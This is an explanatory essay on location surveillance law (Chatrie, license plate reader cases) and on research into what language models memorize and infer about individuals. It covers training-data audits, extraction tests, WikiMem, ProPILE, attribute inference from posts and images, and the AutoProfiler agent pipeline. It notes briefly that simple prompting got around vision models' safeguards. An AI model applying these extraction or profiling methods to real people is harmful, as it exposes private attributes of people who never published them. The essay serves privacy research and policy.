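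The Supreme Court faced the choice between these approaches this year. On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He seemed to be talking on a phone as he approached, so the police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on every phone in a certain area at a certain time. In 2019, Google kept a log called Location History for users who had turned it on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters.

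Google first gave the police data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. The officers picked nine and received two hours of their movements, both within and beyond the 150 meters. They then asked for three names, one of which was Okello Chatrie's. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that obtaining his data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result because he considered the log Chatrie's property.

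Location History was more detailed than the phone company's records in *Carpenter*. It recorded about 720 points a day, compared with 101, and could estimate which floor of a building someone was on. The comparison was harder on duration, because *Carpenter* involved at least a week of data and this case involved two hours. The government argued that two hours of data reveals little about anyone's life, and that looking at a few hours should not count as a search.

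Kagan gave several answers. One, which does not depend on aggregation, is that a single trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. Another is that the Court has never treated Fourth Amendment protection as starting only when an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still conducted a search, and so did the agents in *Katz*, who recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. In a footnote, she asked when a period exempt from the Fourth Amendment would restart, and whether federal and state investigators would each get their own. Kerr had raised much the same puzzles as reasons to reject the mosaic theory, but Kagan used them to reject a time limit, and so to protect more data.

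Her remaining answer was that police could choose the two hours, with hindsight, from an "all-encompassing database" of everywhere each user had been. She argued that taking only a short extract does not reduce that power, because the officers already know which hours they want. She warned that the government would have "a virtual panopticon", a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

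The government also relied on *Knotts*, where officers had followed a car for hours. Kagan distinguished it partly because the beeper was crude and partly because the officers tracked the car only on public roads. People also carry phones indoors. Even in this small sample, the data showed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

The government's last argument was that the third-party doctrine applied, because Location History was optional and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and had not told them in the prompt how much it would record. Almost everything on a phone requires a similar choice. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

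Alito dissented, and his questions about the doctrine are hard to answer. The Court did not overrule *Miller*, so police still need no warrant for bank records, although card payments today can reveal a person's doctors, politics and love life as well as a phone can. Alito asked whether police need a warrant for Google searches and Amazon purchases. He added that one company may now run someone's phone service, maps, payments and shopping, and has reasons to combine the data.

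Solove welcomed the result on TeachPrivacy (2026) and expects the Court to keep narrowing the doctrine until it rarely applies. He also noted a weakness in the reasoning, since bank accounts and telephones were indispensable in the 1970s too. Even a much narrower doctrine would do little for "slowhound", because she posted her complaint where anyone could read it. The justices were protecting a log that users considered their own and that strangers could not open.

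The ruling may not help Chatrie himself. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that he will lose even if it was not, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. Google has moved Location History onto users' devices and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants, but many other apps still collect people's locations.

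### Did the Court end the mosaic theory or relocate it?

The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, suggests that the decision "may spell the practical end" of the mosaic theory. The theory required judges to decide how much data was too much, and they have little left to decide if collecting two hours of data is already a search. The line-up of justices supports this reading, since Alito, who had argued in *Jones* that duration matters, dissented, defending a threshold the majority threw out. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* also concludes that the Court removed *Carpenter*'s time limit, though it regards the decision as a modest step overall.

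Others think the Court now applies the theory to the database as a whole rather than to each query. Michael Soyfer of the Institute for Justice, a group that litigates against police camera networks, said that the justices "drilled down on what was in the database", according to The Record's *License plate cameras may be next target*. On this reading, judges should focus more on what the police could find out with a system than on what they looked up in a given case. Gray and Citron proposed a similar approach.

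The database reading explains more of the opinion. Gorsuch asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two invaded his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for the same time without a search. Both methods could reveal the same amount, but an officer must decide in advance whom to follow, while Google's log already covered hundreds of millions of users and included their past movements. Kagan's answer therefore depends on Google having accumulated the data, even though she refused to measure how much of it reached the police. Stevens & Lee are right that judges no longer need to count hours of phone location data, because someone else has already assembled the mosaic.

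The decision does not protect every large database of public facts. Kagan also relied on phones entering private places and on users treating the log as a personal journal, and neither applies to Joan's race results. She stressed that *Knotts* was about public roads, and she left it in place. But Jones's Jeep had been on public roads too, and she cited with approval the five justices who thought tracking it was a search, so the distinction does not fully settle the question. Lower courts must now decide how to treat a vast, searchable record of events that all took place in public.

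### License plate readers

Judges have faced this question directly in cases about license plate readers. The cameras photograph passing vehicles, and software stores each plate number with its place and time in a database that police can search. Plate numbers are public, since the law requires drivers to display them so that others can identify the car. The leading vendor, Flock Safety, says it has 90,000 to 100,000 cameras on public roads and collects data on about 20 billion plates a month, according to The Record.

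Until this year nearly every court ruled for the police. In 2020 the highest court of Massachusetts accepted that enough cameras in enough places could invade a reasonable expectation of privacy, but found that four cameras on two bridges did not. In *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "close and difficult". Investigators of ten robberies around Cleveland had searched two networks, with between 1,800 and 3,000 cameras in the area, for a black Chevrolet Camaro with a temporary license plate. One photograph led them to Lawrence Sturdivant. The record held 26 images of his car, taken over about six weeks.

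Judge Calabrese ruled that this was not a search. The images left "considerable stretches of obscurity", he wrote, and none showed the car at a home or late at night. The investigators had not saved their full search results, so nobody knows how many other images they saw. Calabrese acknowledged that police could use such a system to uncover someone's habits, but he declined to treat a potential invasion of privacy as an actual one.

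In the civil suit *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), two drivers challenged the city's entire network of 176 Flock cameras, which had photographed one of their cars about 475 times and the other about 325 times in four and a half months. Judge Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia held in January that they could challenge the collection of the images but not police searches of the database, since nobody had looked them up outside the lawsuit. The cameras stood in 75 clusters across 66 square miles, and the city generally kept the data for 21 days. On days when the cameras photographed one of the two cars more than once, the sightings were on average about 45 to 50 minutes and several miles apart. Davis concluded that the system could not reconstruct the whole of anyone's movements. He wrote that this kind of surveillance could become unconstitutional at some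 point but had not yet done so in Norfolk.

Davis also rejected the drivers' argument that the images amounted to a search if police could combine them with other information to work out a person's movements. He called this a jigsaw theory and replied that in *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case, the challenged data was already nearly complete, and police needed other sources mainly to interpret it or identify a person who appeared as a dot. He reasoned that the more gaps detectives have to fill by interviewing people or watching a house, the weaker the claim that the cameras tracked anyone.

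The mosaic theory is of seriously limited help to someone like Joan, because judges have used it to protect people against one comprehensive record, while her trouble comes from somebody joining four incomplete ones. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor, told The Record that it is a mistake to consider plate readers in isolation, because police databases connect them to video, social media records and files on individuals, so a plate often leads to the other records.

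*Chatrie* weakens the Ohio ruling more than the Norfolk one. Calabrese relied heavily on how little the investigators had obtained, but Kagan has since written that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". Davis had already considered what the database could do, as the database reading requires, and found it too sparse. Kagan's remark about public roads could still support both rulings, and Flock relies on it too. The company says its cameras capture single moments in public view, unlike a phone that reports continuously from public and private places.

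Since June the courts have split. In September a district court held that using Flock cameras was not a search, according to the headline of Reason's *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"* (2026). In October Judge Sara Hill, in Oklahoma, suppressed evidence from the cameras, calling them "indiscriminate mass surveillance". A deputy had looked up a car on the highway without a warrant, for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of data with more than fifty sightings in several states. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, Tokson (2026) interprets recent federal and state cases as a sign that the cameras are unconstitutional.

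That was on November 10. Two weeks later Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, refused to suppress plate reader evidence against a man accused of taking a minor across state lines for sex. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and relied on the rule from *Knotts* that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements.

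The amount of data does not explain these results, as the next table shows.

| Case | Source of the data | Average points per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Cell tower records | 101 | Search |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's Location History | About 720 | Search |
| Cleveland (2025) | Plate readers | About 0.6 | Not a search |
| Norfolk (January 2026) | Plate readers | 2 to 3 | Not a search |
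| Oklahoma (October 2026) | Plate readers | About 1.7 | Evidence suppressed |

The Norfolk figure describes two of the most frequently photographed drivers in the city, and the Cleveland figure counts only the images that survived in the record. The Oklahoma driver still won with fewer sightings a day than the Norfolk drivers, who lost. His sightings covered several states instead of one city, and an officer had actually looked him up, without any suspicion that the judge could identify. Those differences may matter more than the number of sightings a day.

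*Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights* (Jones and Freemon, 2026) reports that a convicted felon linked to five armed robberies in North Texas is challenging on appeal the use of Flock cameras to track him. Sturdivant's case has reached the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio. *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches* (Crocker, 2026) explains that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union filed a brief there on November 9 asking the judges to require a warrant. When Calabrese ruled in 2025, no federal appeals court had decided, in a criminal case since *Carpenter*, whether searching a plate reader database is a Fourth Amendment search.

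## What does a model retain about the people in its training data?

What a language model can reveal about someone depends on what its training corpus contained and how much of that information the weights retained, because the model keeps no copy of the corpus. A police database, by contrast, can return any record it stores.

### Passports, résumés and faces

Companies seldom disclose what they train their models on, so researchers study public datasets instead. One of the largest is DataComp CommonPool, which pairs 12.8 billion images with captions for training models that connect pictures with words. Its curators built it from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. CommonPool is not a language model corpus, but developers of language models draw on the same archive. People have downloaded DataComp's datasets about 2.2 million times.

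In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a random 12.8 million samples, a thousandth of the dataset. They used software to read text in the images and ran a Microsoft tool that flags likely names, card numbers and other identifiers. They then checked flagged samples by eye, because the tool often mistook random digits for ID numbers.

The dataset contained credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, passports and Social Security numbers. In 142 samples, a full name appeared next to that person's race, religion or sexual orientation, often in a picture from a news story. One image showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Some files also carried hidden data from the camera. Of 5,000 rechecked images with location tags, 28.6% gave a precise latitude and longitude.

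To count résumés, the team began with a keyword search that returned 3,634 images, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. It then kept a résumé only if a LinkedIn profile, a news story or a similar page under the same name matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. That left 168. Since the audited subset is a thousandth of CommonPool, the full dataset probably contains about 168,000 such résumés, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number should be higher, because the search missed résumés without its keywords and the check excluded anyone with no public profile.

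A résumé is already a small aggregation of personal data that its owner made for employers. Most of the 168 résumés included a phone number, an email address and a physical address, and some also listed religion, disability or a criminal record. Some included other people's details, such as referees' phone numbers and children's dates of birth.

Most of the résumés came from image-hosting sites, and 20 appeared on more than one, so the owners may not know where all the copies are. In another case, an account under someone's own name had posted a military document showing a Social Security number. A second site had copied the image, and CommonPool pointed to the copy, which deleting the original post would not have removed.

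### What the filters missed

CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by running a face detector, and the standard download script blurs every face it found. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. The team checked all of these and found that 854 showed real people, while the rest were drawings or mistakes. That is 0.85% of the sample, or an estimated 109 million images across the dataset, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

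Most of these faces are tiny and would be hard to recognize. But 52 of the 854 images had a name with them, and blurring a face does not remove the name from the caption. The curators also published the position of every face they detected so that users could blur it, but anyone can use the same list to extract the faces and build a collection of them.

Removing names looks more promising, and companies now use language models to do it, but the models miss some kinds of names more often than others. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organization, disease, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite resembles the mineral adamite. Given a sentence about finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, popular models classified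 Adomite as a substance. The share of names the models caught (recall) was 20–40% lower for these names than for common American first names. The test sentences were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary web pages would probably cause fewer mistakes, but people with unusual names would still get less protection than people with common names such as Williams.

The main problem is that filters check one page at a time, which better detection would not fix. Most filters look for things that are sensitive or identifying in themselves. A filter might remove the email address from Joan's staff page. The race results and the dog's photograph contain nothing sensitive, and the forum complaint is sensitive but names nobody. All four pages would stay in the corpus, and together they would still reveal that Joan is having fertility treatment.

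To catch this, a filter would have to compare pages with one another. A dataset of 12.8 billion items has about 8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs, and in Joan's case the filter would also have to treat a dog's name as significant. A developer could instead delete every personal name from the corpus. That would break the link to Joan, but it would also keep the model from learning about presidents, novelists and scientists. Similarly, deleting every phone number would remove useful ones, such as those of emergency clinics.

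Hong and colleagues cite evidence that when developers remove only some of the personal information from a corpus, a model may memorize more of what is left.

### Copied passages and remembered facts

The simplest test for memorization, which Google ran on VaultGemma, gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly memorized the passage, but if it doesn't, another prompt might still succeed.

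Repetition matters because each copy of a passage shifts the weights a little further toward predicting it. Suppose, in a much simplified case, that every copy of the charity's caption raises the odds of "Biscuit" after "Joan Petrie with her greyhound" by 5%, starting from a probability of 0.001. One copy barely changes the probability, but a hundred copies raise it to about 12%, and two hundred to about 95%. In real training, the shifts shrink as the model improves, and other pages pull the weights in other directions. Still, this is roughly why a model can recite a famous speech but not a club newsletter.

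Early extraction research, much of it by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues between 2019 and 2021, showed that the right prompt could make a model reproduce strings that were rare or even unique in its training data. Later researchers recovered personal information from ChatGPT and more than a thousand training images from image generators.

Dimitri Staufer's WikiMem method tests for retained facts instead of copied text. It takes a fact about a person, such as where he lives, and writes it as a sentence in several wordings. It then swaps in false answers of the same kind, so that other places replace the true one, and measures how probable the model finds each version. To allow for answers that are common anyway, it compares the score with that of the same sentence about "this person":

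score = ln P(answer | name) − ln P(answer | "this person").

The model counts as having memorized the fact if a true answer ranks first in most of the wordings.

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, ranked a true answer first in 47% of test sentences about 100 well-known people. The result could depend on the wording. In a variant of the test that supplies the first two letters of the answer, the model correctly completed "Jussi Jääskeläinen's birthplace is mi" as Mikkeli, a Finnish town, but Mikkeli fell well down the ranking when "birth location" replaced "birthplace". A single failed question is therefore weak evidence that a model has not retained a fact.

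For aggregation, it matters most whether a model connects facts about the same person. A phone number that appears in unrelated text harms hardly anyone, because nobody can tell whose it is. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) defines a fact in a set about one person as a *linkable* leak if the model is more likely to produce it when given the rest of the set than when given nothing.

Researchers tested OPT-1.3B, an open model whose training data included the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus. From the Pile they collected 10,000 people whose name, phone number, email address and postal address were linked in the text. They gave the model some of a person's details and asked for another. The probability that the model produces the right phone number is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token of the number. If a number takes ten tokens and the model gives each correct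 one a probability of 0.4, the result is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%.

Even if a chatbot gives a person's correct number only once in 10,000 answers, 10,000 people asking ten times each would get it about ten times. Kim and colleagues found that well-designed prompts could extract a significant portion of the personal details in the training data. Someone with access to the weights and a few hundred training examples could extract far more. They tested OPT-1.3B, a small model from an earlier generation, so its exact leakage rates are a poor guide to current systems.

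### Do facts from separate pages come together?

Suppose all four of Joan's pages are in a corpus. Training on the staff page makes her employer's name slightly more likely after "Joan Petrie", and training on the caption does the same for the greyhound. No single page mentions both, but a user who asked about her job and then about her pets could learn both. Only the shared name connects these facts, so the model may also attach one Joan Petrie's criminal conviction to another.

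Connecting "slowhound" to Joan is much harder, because no page states the connection. The model would have to infer it during training from the dog, the Tuesday run and the town. Training only improves a model's predictions of the next token, and knowing who "slowhound" is would make almost no passage in the corpus easier to predict. Training therefore seems unlikely to teach the model this link for someone as obscure as Joan. If it did, the result would be an aggregation harm in the strict sense, with no single page as its source.

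What a model retains also depends on word order. The charity's caption puts Joan's name before the dog's, so training on it makes "Biscuit" more likely after "Joan Petrie" but does not directly make "Joan Petrie" more likely after "Biscuit". A model that can name Joan's dog may therefore be unable to help a stranger who knows only the dog and wants to find the owner, as someone trying to expose "slowhound" would.

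Kim and colleagues' results don't show how much a model combines details from separate documents, because they looked for people whose details the Pile already linked. One of their examples is a single sentence with a name, an address, a phone number and an email address. A model that supplies the phone number when given the other details may only be recalling that sentence. Tests on celebrities have the same weakness, since a Wikipedia biography puts a birthplace, a spouse and an employer on one page.

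A model's answers alone cannot show what it retains about a person, because it can reach the same correct answer in different ways. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists four. The model may have memorized a record, inferred the fact from cues in the question, combined indirect clues from its training data, or fallen back on what is true of most people. These are easiest to tell apart when the fact is hard to guess. A full date of birth has more than 35,000 possible values, so if a model gets it right for many people, their dates of birth must have been in its training data.

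### What GPT-4o produced about 303 people

Staufer and Morehouse studied what models associate with the names of ordinary people. They chose 50 features, from eye color and occupation to medical conditions and criminal convictions, and began by checking that their method could tell a known person from an unknown one.

The researchers tested eight models on two groups of 100 names. One group was people with long, much-visited Wikipedia pages. The other was invented names, which they made by recombining real first names and surnames from different countries and checking that nobody online had them. For each name they measured *confidence*, meaning how far a model's answers to different wordings of a question converged on one value. Most models were clearly more confident about the celebrities than about the invented names.

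Accuracy on the celebrities varied with model size. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and both wrong answers and missed facts lowered them. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47, while the small open models Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B scored 0.19 and 0.16. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right about dates of birth at least 83% of the time, so they had clearly retained facts about these people. The larger commercial models also reproduced religion, party membership and sexual orientation, often with more than 80% of their answers correct. However, several models confidently but wrongly described people as ambidextrous.

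Next, 303 EU residents used a web tool to test what GPT-4o would say about them. Each participant entered their full name, chose three features and gave the true answers. GPT-4o's first choice was correct 45% of the time. For 11 of the 50 features, it was correct at least 60% of the time.

The headline result needs careful interpretation because some of the 11 features are probably easy to guess. GPT-4o was right about awards received for two people out of three. It was right about the number of people the participant had killed for seven out of eight, but the correct answer was presumably none. Sex, sexual orientation, native language, eye color and hair color made up about a third of the tests and nearly two-thirds of the correct answers.

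The method also gives the model a hint, the first two characters of each true answer. The tool cannot get the probability of a finished sentence from a commercial model, so it prompts the model to complete a partial one. It adds 20 random pairs of characters as decoys. For a participant with blue eyes, GPT-4o would receive prompts such as "Joan Petrie's eye color is bl", and decoys ending in pairs such as "ba" and "ho", in up to five wordings. The tool then ranks the answers, mostly by how often each one came up.

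Staufer and Morehouse note that GPT-4o did well even on less common traits such as blue eyes, which it would have missed by always guessing brown. They treat this as exploratory evidence against simple guessing, but the two-letter hints in the prompts weaken it. Every random pair of letters contains a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can appear only when they begin a participant's own answer. A blue-eyed person's prompts therefore include "bl" and never "br". GPT-4o could still turn a decoy such as "bo" into "brown", so the hint doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it makes one more likely. The comparison with "this person" hardly corrects for this, because it affects only the part of the ranking that carries 5% of the weight. A fairer test would supply the same two letters with a stranger's name and count how often the model was still right.

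Names can also give a model hints about people. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. Suppose a model gives "Portuguese" a probability of 0.9 as the native language of someone called João Ferreira, and 0.02 for "this person". The score is ln 45, or 3.8, which looks like a strong association with this man, but the model could produce it from his name without having seen any page about him. Staufer and Morehouse acknowledge that subtracting the baseline cannot distinguish guesses based on a name from information the model retained about the person.

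Whether a participant's name was rare made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, which was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones. If the model were recalling records of individuals, a rare name should have helped, because the model would associate it with fewer people.

The most useful evidence comes from facts that ordinary people put online and that nobody could guess from a name.

| Feature | People who tested it | GPT-4o correct | Participant said the fact was online |
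|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |

Twenty-five of the 30 people who asked about their occupation said it was online, and GPT-4o got two right, even when given the first two letters. This suggests that it had retained very little about most of them as individuals. The test may understate what the model retained, since the tool tends to cut answers down to one word, which can make a job title such as "assistant payroll manager" incomplete. A name alone may also belong to dozens of people.

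One result does point toward memorization. GPT-4o was right about 60.8% of the facts that participants had seen or posted online, and 32.2% of the others. But the facts that were online were often the easy ones, such as gender. If GPT-4o were equally accurate on each feature whether or not it was online, we calculate from the study's figures that it would still be right about roughly 54% of the facts online and 38% of the rest. The mix of features therefore accounts for about half of the gap. Some of the remainder could be recall, and some could arise because people are more likely to believe a fact is online once a chatbot has produced it.

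The audit shows that a commercial model retains a good deal about famous people and can guess some traits of everyone else. The audit is weak evidence that GPT-4o stored facts about the 303 participants. The confidence scores for participants fell in two clusters between those for celebrities and those for invented names, so the model may well have stored facts about a few of them. GPT-5 was already available when the study appeared, and larger models did better on the celebrities, so a newer model might recall more.

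A model's guess about a person can still harm them. If a model keeps giving the same wrong religion for a named person, readers may believe it, whether the model learned it from a page in its training data or inferred it from a stereotype. Staufer and Morehouse therefore recommend treating consistent outputs about a person as personal data even when they are false. Whether a model's weights are personal data is a separate question under European law.

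The participants regarded only 4% of the outputs as privacy violations, but 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct personal data about them. These answers are compatible because the participants mostly tested harmless details such as hair color. A different group, surveyed earlier, had worried most about phone numbers, home addresses and medical conditions. Fewer than 3% of the participants tested a phone number or a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of those right. The 4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how they would react if a model correctly stated their medical condition.

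### Taking facts out again

Deduplication means deleting repeated copies from the corpus before training. In the simplified example of Joan's caption, cutting two hundred copies to one would lower the probability of "Biscuit" from 95% back to about 0.1%. Deduplication is one of the easier ways to reduce memorization, but it misses some copies. CommonPool's curators removed duplicate entries, but the same résumé could still appear at several web addresses.

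Deduplication does little about a fact spread over many pages. If fifty news reports give a councilor's home address in fifty different sentences, there are no duplicates to delete, and each report strengthens the model's association between the councilor and the address. Joan's four pages are all different, so they would all stay in the training data. Privacy guarantees that cover one sequence at a time also give weaker protection to a fact that appears in many sequences.

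Unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without the expense of retraining it. Staufer and Morehouse describe unlearning as making progress, but say it is still hard to scale and hard to prove that a model has forgotten the data. A clever prompt or further training can sometimes bring the data back. Chatbot settings that let people delete "memories" remove notes the service has stored about a user, but don't change the model's weights.

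To use unlearning, a developer also needs a list of what the model should forget. If Joan makes a request, the developer can search the corpus for her name and would find the staff page, the race results and the photograph. The search would miss the forum complaint, which she most wants gone, because her name isn't on it. To have it removed, she would have to tell the developer that she is "slowhound".

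## What can a model infer about a person that nobody published?

GPT-4o seems to have retained little about most of the 303 people who tested it, but a model can still deduce someone's age or home city even if no web page states them, which is called attribute inference.

### How GPT-4 placed a driver in Melbourne

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave GPT-4 a forum comment complaining about a nasty intersection on the writer's commute, where the writer always gets stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The researchers modeled the comment on real posts to avoid exposing a real user. The comment names no place, but GPT-4 answered that the writer was from Melbourne.

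In a hook turn, a driver turns right from the left-hand lane. Melbourne uses the maneuver at some junctions to keep turning cars off the tram tracks, and few drivers elsewhere encounter it. Road rules, visitor guides and residents' complaints mention hook turns and Melbourne together, so a model trained on them learns to associate the two. Suppose one forum user in 500 lives in Melbourne, and people there are 5,000 times as likely as others to complain about hook turns. By Bayes' rule, such a complaint raises the probability that its writer lives there from 0.2% to 91%. The guess could still be wrong, since cyclists make hook turns in other cities too.

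The inference combines one remark by the driver with what many strangers wrote about a city. The training data need not include anything the driver wrote, because the remark is in the prompt.

The paper's other examples work the same way. Someone who remembers watching the 1969 moon landing in first grade was about 60 in 2023. A Swiss student who had to do "RS" before university is almost certainly a man, because RS is army recruit school, which only men have to attend.

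### Testing models on Reddit users

To measure how often such inferences succeed, Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. They recorded what they could tell from the comments about each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could also search the web and see which forum each comment came from. They kept the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. The models saw only the comments and gave three guesses for each attribute.

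GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time (top-1 accuracy), and one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time (top-3 accuracy). Bigger models did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. The labeling took two people about 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, so it was roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. It was faster partly because the script sent eight requests at once.

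The Reddit users never confirmed the labels, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers, who can be wrong. The labels also cover only about two of the eight attributes per user, and just 40 of the 520 users have an income label. Most people's comments gave the readers no firm basis for judging most attributes, and the test left those cases out.

The comments date from 2012 to 2016 and could have been in the models' training data. To check whether models were reproducing them, the researchers ran a continuation test like Google's for VaultGemma on most of the models, using 720 longer comments. The close matches were well-known jokes, web addresses and similar text that appears all over the web. Neither this test nor Google's could rule out that a model had retained facts about a user.

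### Invented people and newer models

Language models can infer personal attributes that nobody has published, as a test on fictional people showed. For *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) wrote profiles for 300 fictional people and had language models play them in Reddit-style discussions, with instructions to reflect each profile without stating its contents. The dataset, SynthPAI, has 7,823 comments, which 40 volunteers could barely tell from real ones. GPT-4 was the best of 18 models at inferring the attributes, with 76% of its first guesses correct. Because the people were fictional, it could only have worked from the comments and general knowledge.

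However, SynthPAI is probably easier than inferring attributes from real people's comments. When human readers inferred attributes from the SynthPAI comments, 83% of their answers matched the profiles. The researchers kept only the labels that matched, which removed the cases where the comments would mislead a sensible reader. The 83% match rate also suggests that some of the labels for the real Reddit users are wrong.

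Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, tested newer models on SynthPAI. They also built AutoProfiler, which uses four separate agents to plan, fetch comments in batches of ten, extract personal details, and resolve contradictions. The table below shows top-1 accuracy, with the original GPT-4 results on real Reddit users for comparison.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real users | GPT-4, SynthPAI | GPT-5, SynthPAI | GPT-5 with AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
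|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised average accuracy across the eight attributes in SynthPAI only from 78% to 80%. Dividing the work among agents raised GPT-5's average to 90%. Someone who wants to profile a stranger may therefore gain more from organizing the task well than from waiting for a better model. SynthPAI has been public since 2024, so GPT-5 may have trained on it, and GPT-5's scores could be slightly too high.

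### Photographs

Models can also infer personal attributes from pictures. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested them on inconspicuous online images, and the best model was right 77.6% of the time. Simple prompting got around the models' safeguards.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) compared text alone with text plus images, scoring each model from 0 to 100. Adding images raised one model's score for a person's appearance from 1.28 to 33.93, and Google's Gemini scored 99.82 for sex. No model reached 6 for income, far below the income scores in the table, probably because people seldom reveal their income and the Reddit tests covered it only where a reader had found a clue.

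*MultiPriv* (2025), a test of more than 50 models, concludes that the risk comes more from reasoning about what a picture shows than from recognizing it. The charity's photograph of Joan reveals little on its own, but a model can build an increasingly detailed profile by combining several images, according to *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026).

### Correct inferences, wrong ones and guesses about groups

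A correct inference can do the same damage as a disclosure. If a model works out from "slowhound"'s posts which town she lives in, a stalker can use that as easily as if she had written it down. But protecting herself would be harder, because no page names the town and she doesn't know which remark revealed it.

A wrong inference does harm when somebody believes it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides good evidence on errors because its subjects reported their own details. In Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1,057 people donated their complete ChatGPT histories. These were private conversations, but a model can draw the same kinds of inference from public posts. The researchers removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to infer age bracket,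 gender and country from the rest.

We calculate from the study's figures that the model was right about country for 81% of users, gender for 76% and age bracket for 52%. Always giving the most common answer would have been right for 43%, 66% and 40%. The model's errors were systematic. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, identified only 53% of the Pakistanis as living in Pakistan, and got the age bracket wrong for all 59 people aged 45 or over. The researchers found, in a sample of its explanations, that it treated technical topics as a sign of being male or Western, fluent English as a sign of being American, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth.

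These are guesses about groups. "Most people who ask about Linux are men" may be true of Linux users, but we learn little from it about the woman who asked. A statistical guess is harmless if whoever receives it treats it as one. A company that uses it to decide who sees an advertisement for an engineering job will leave out many women engineers, who will never know. Even when the guesses are right on average, they are wrong about the same people each time. Zaman and Garimella conclude that the model exposes people who fit its stereotypes and misdescribes those who don't.

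Models also invent details that no clue supports. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional users and asked them to do tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model classified the resulting 143,616 claims about users. On average, 31% had no basis in the three facts and another 10.5% were based on stereotypes.

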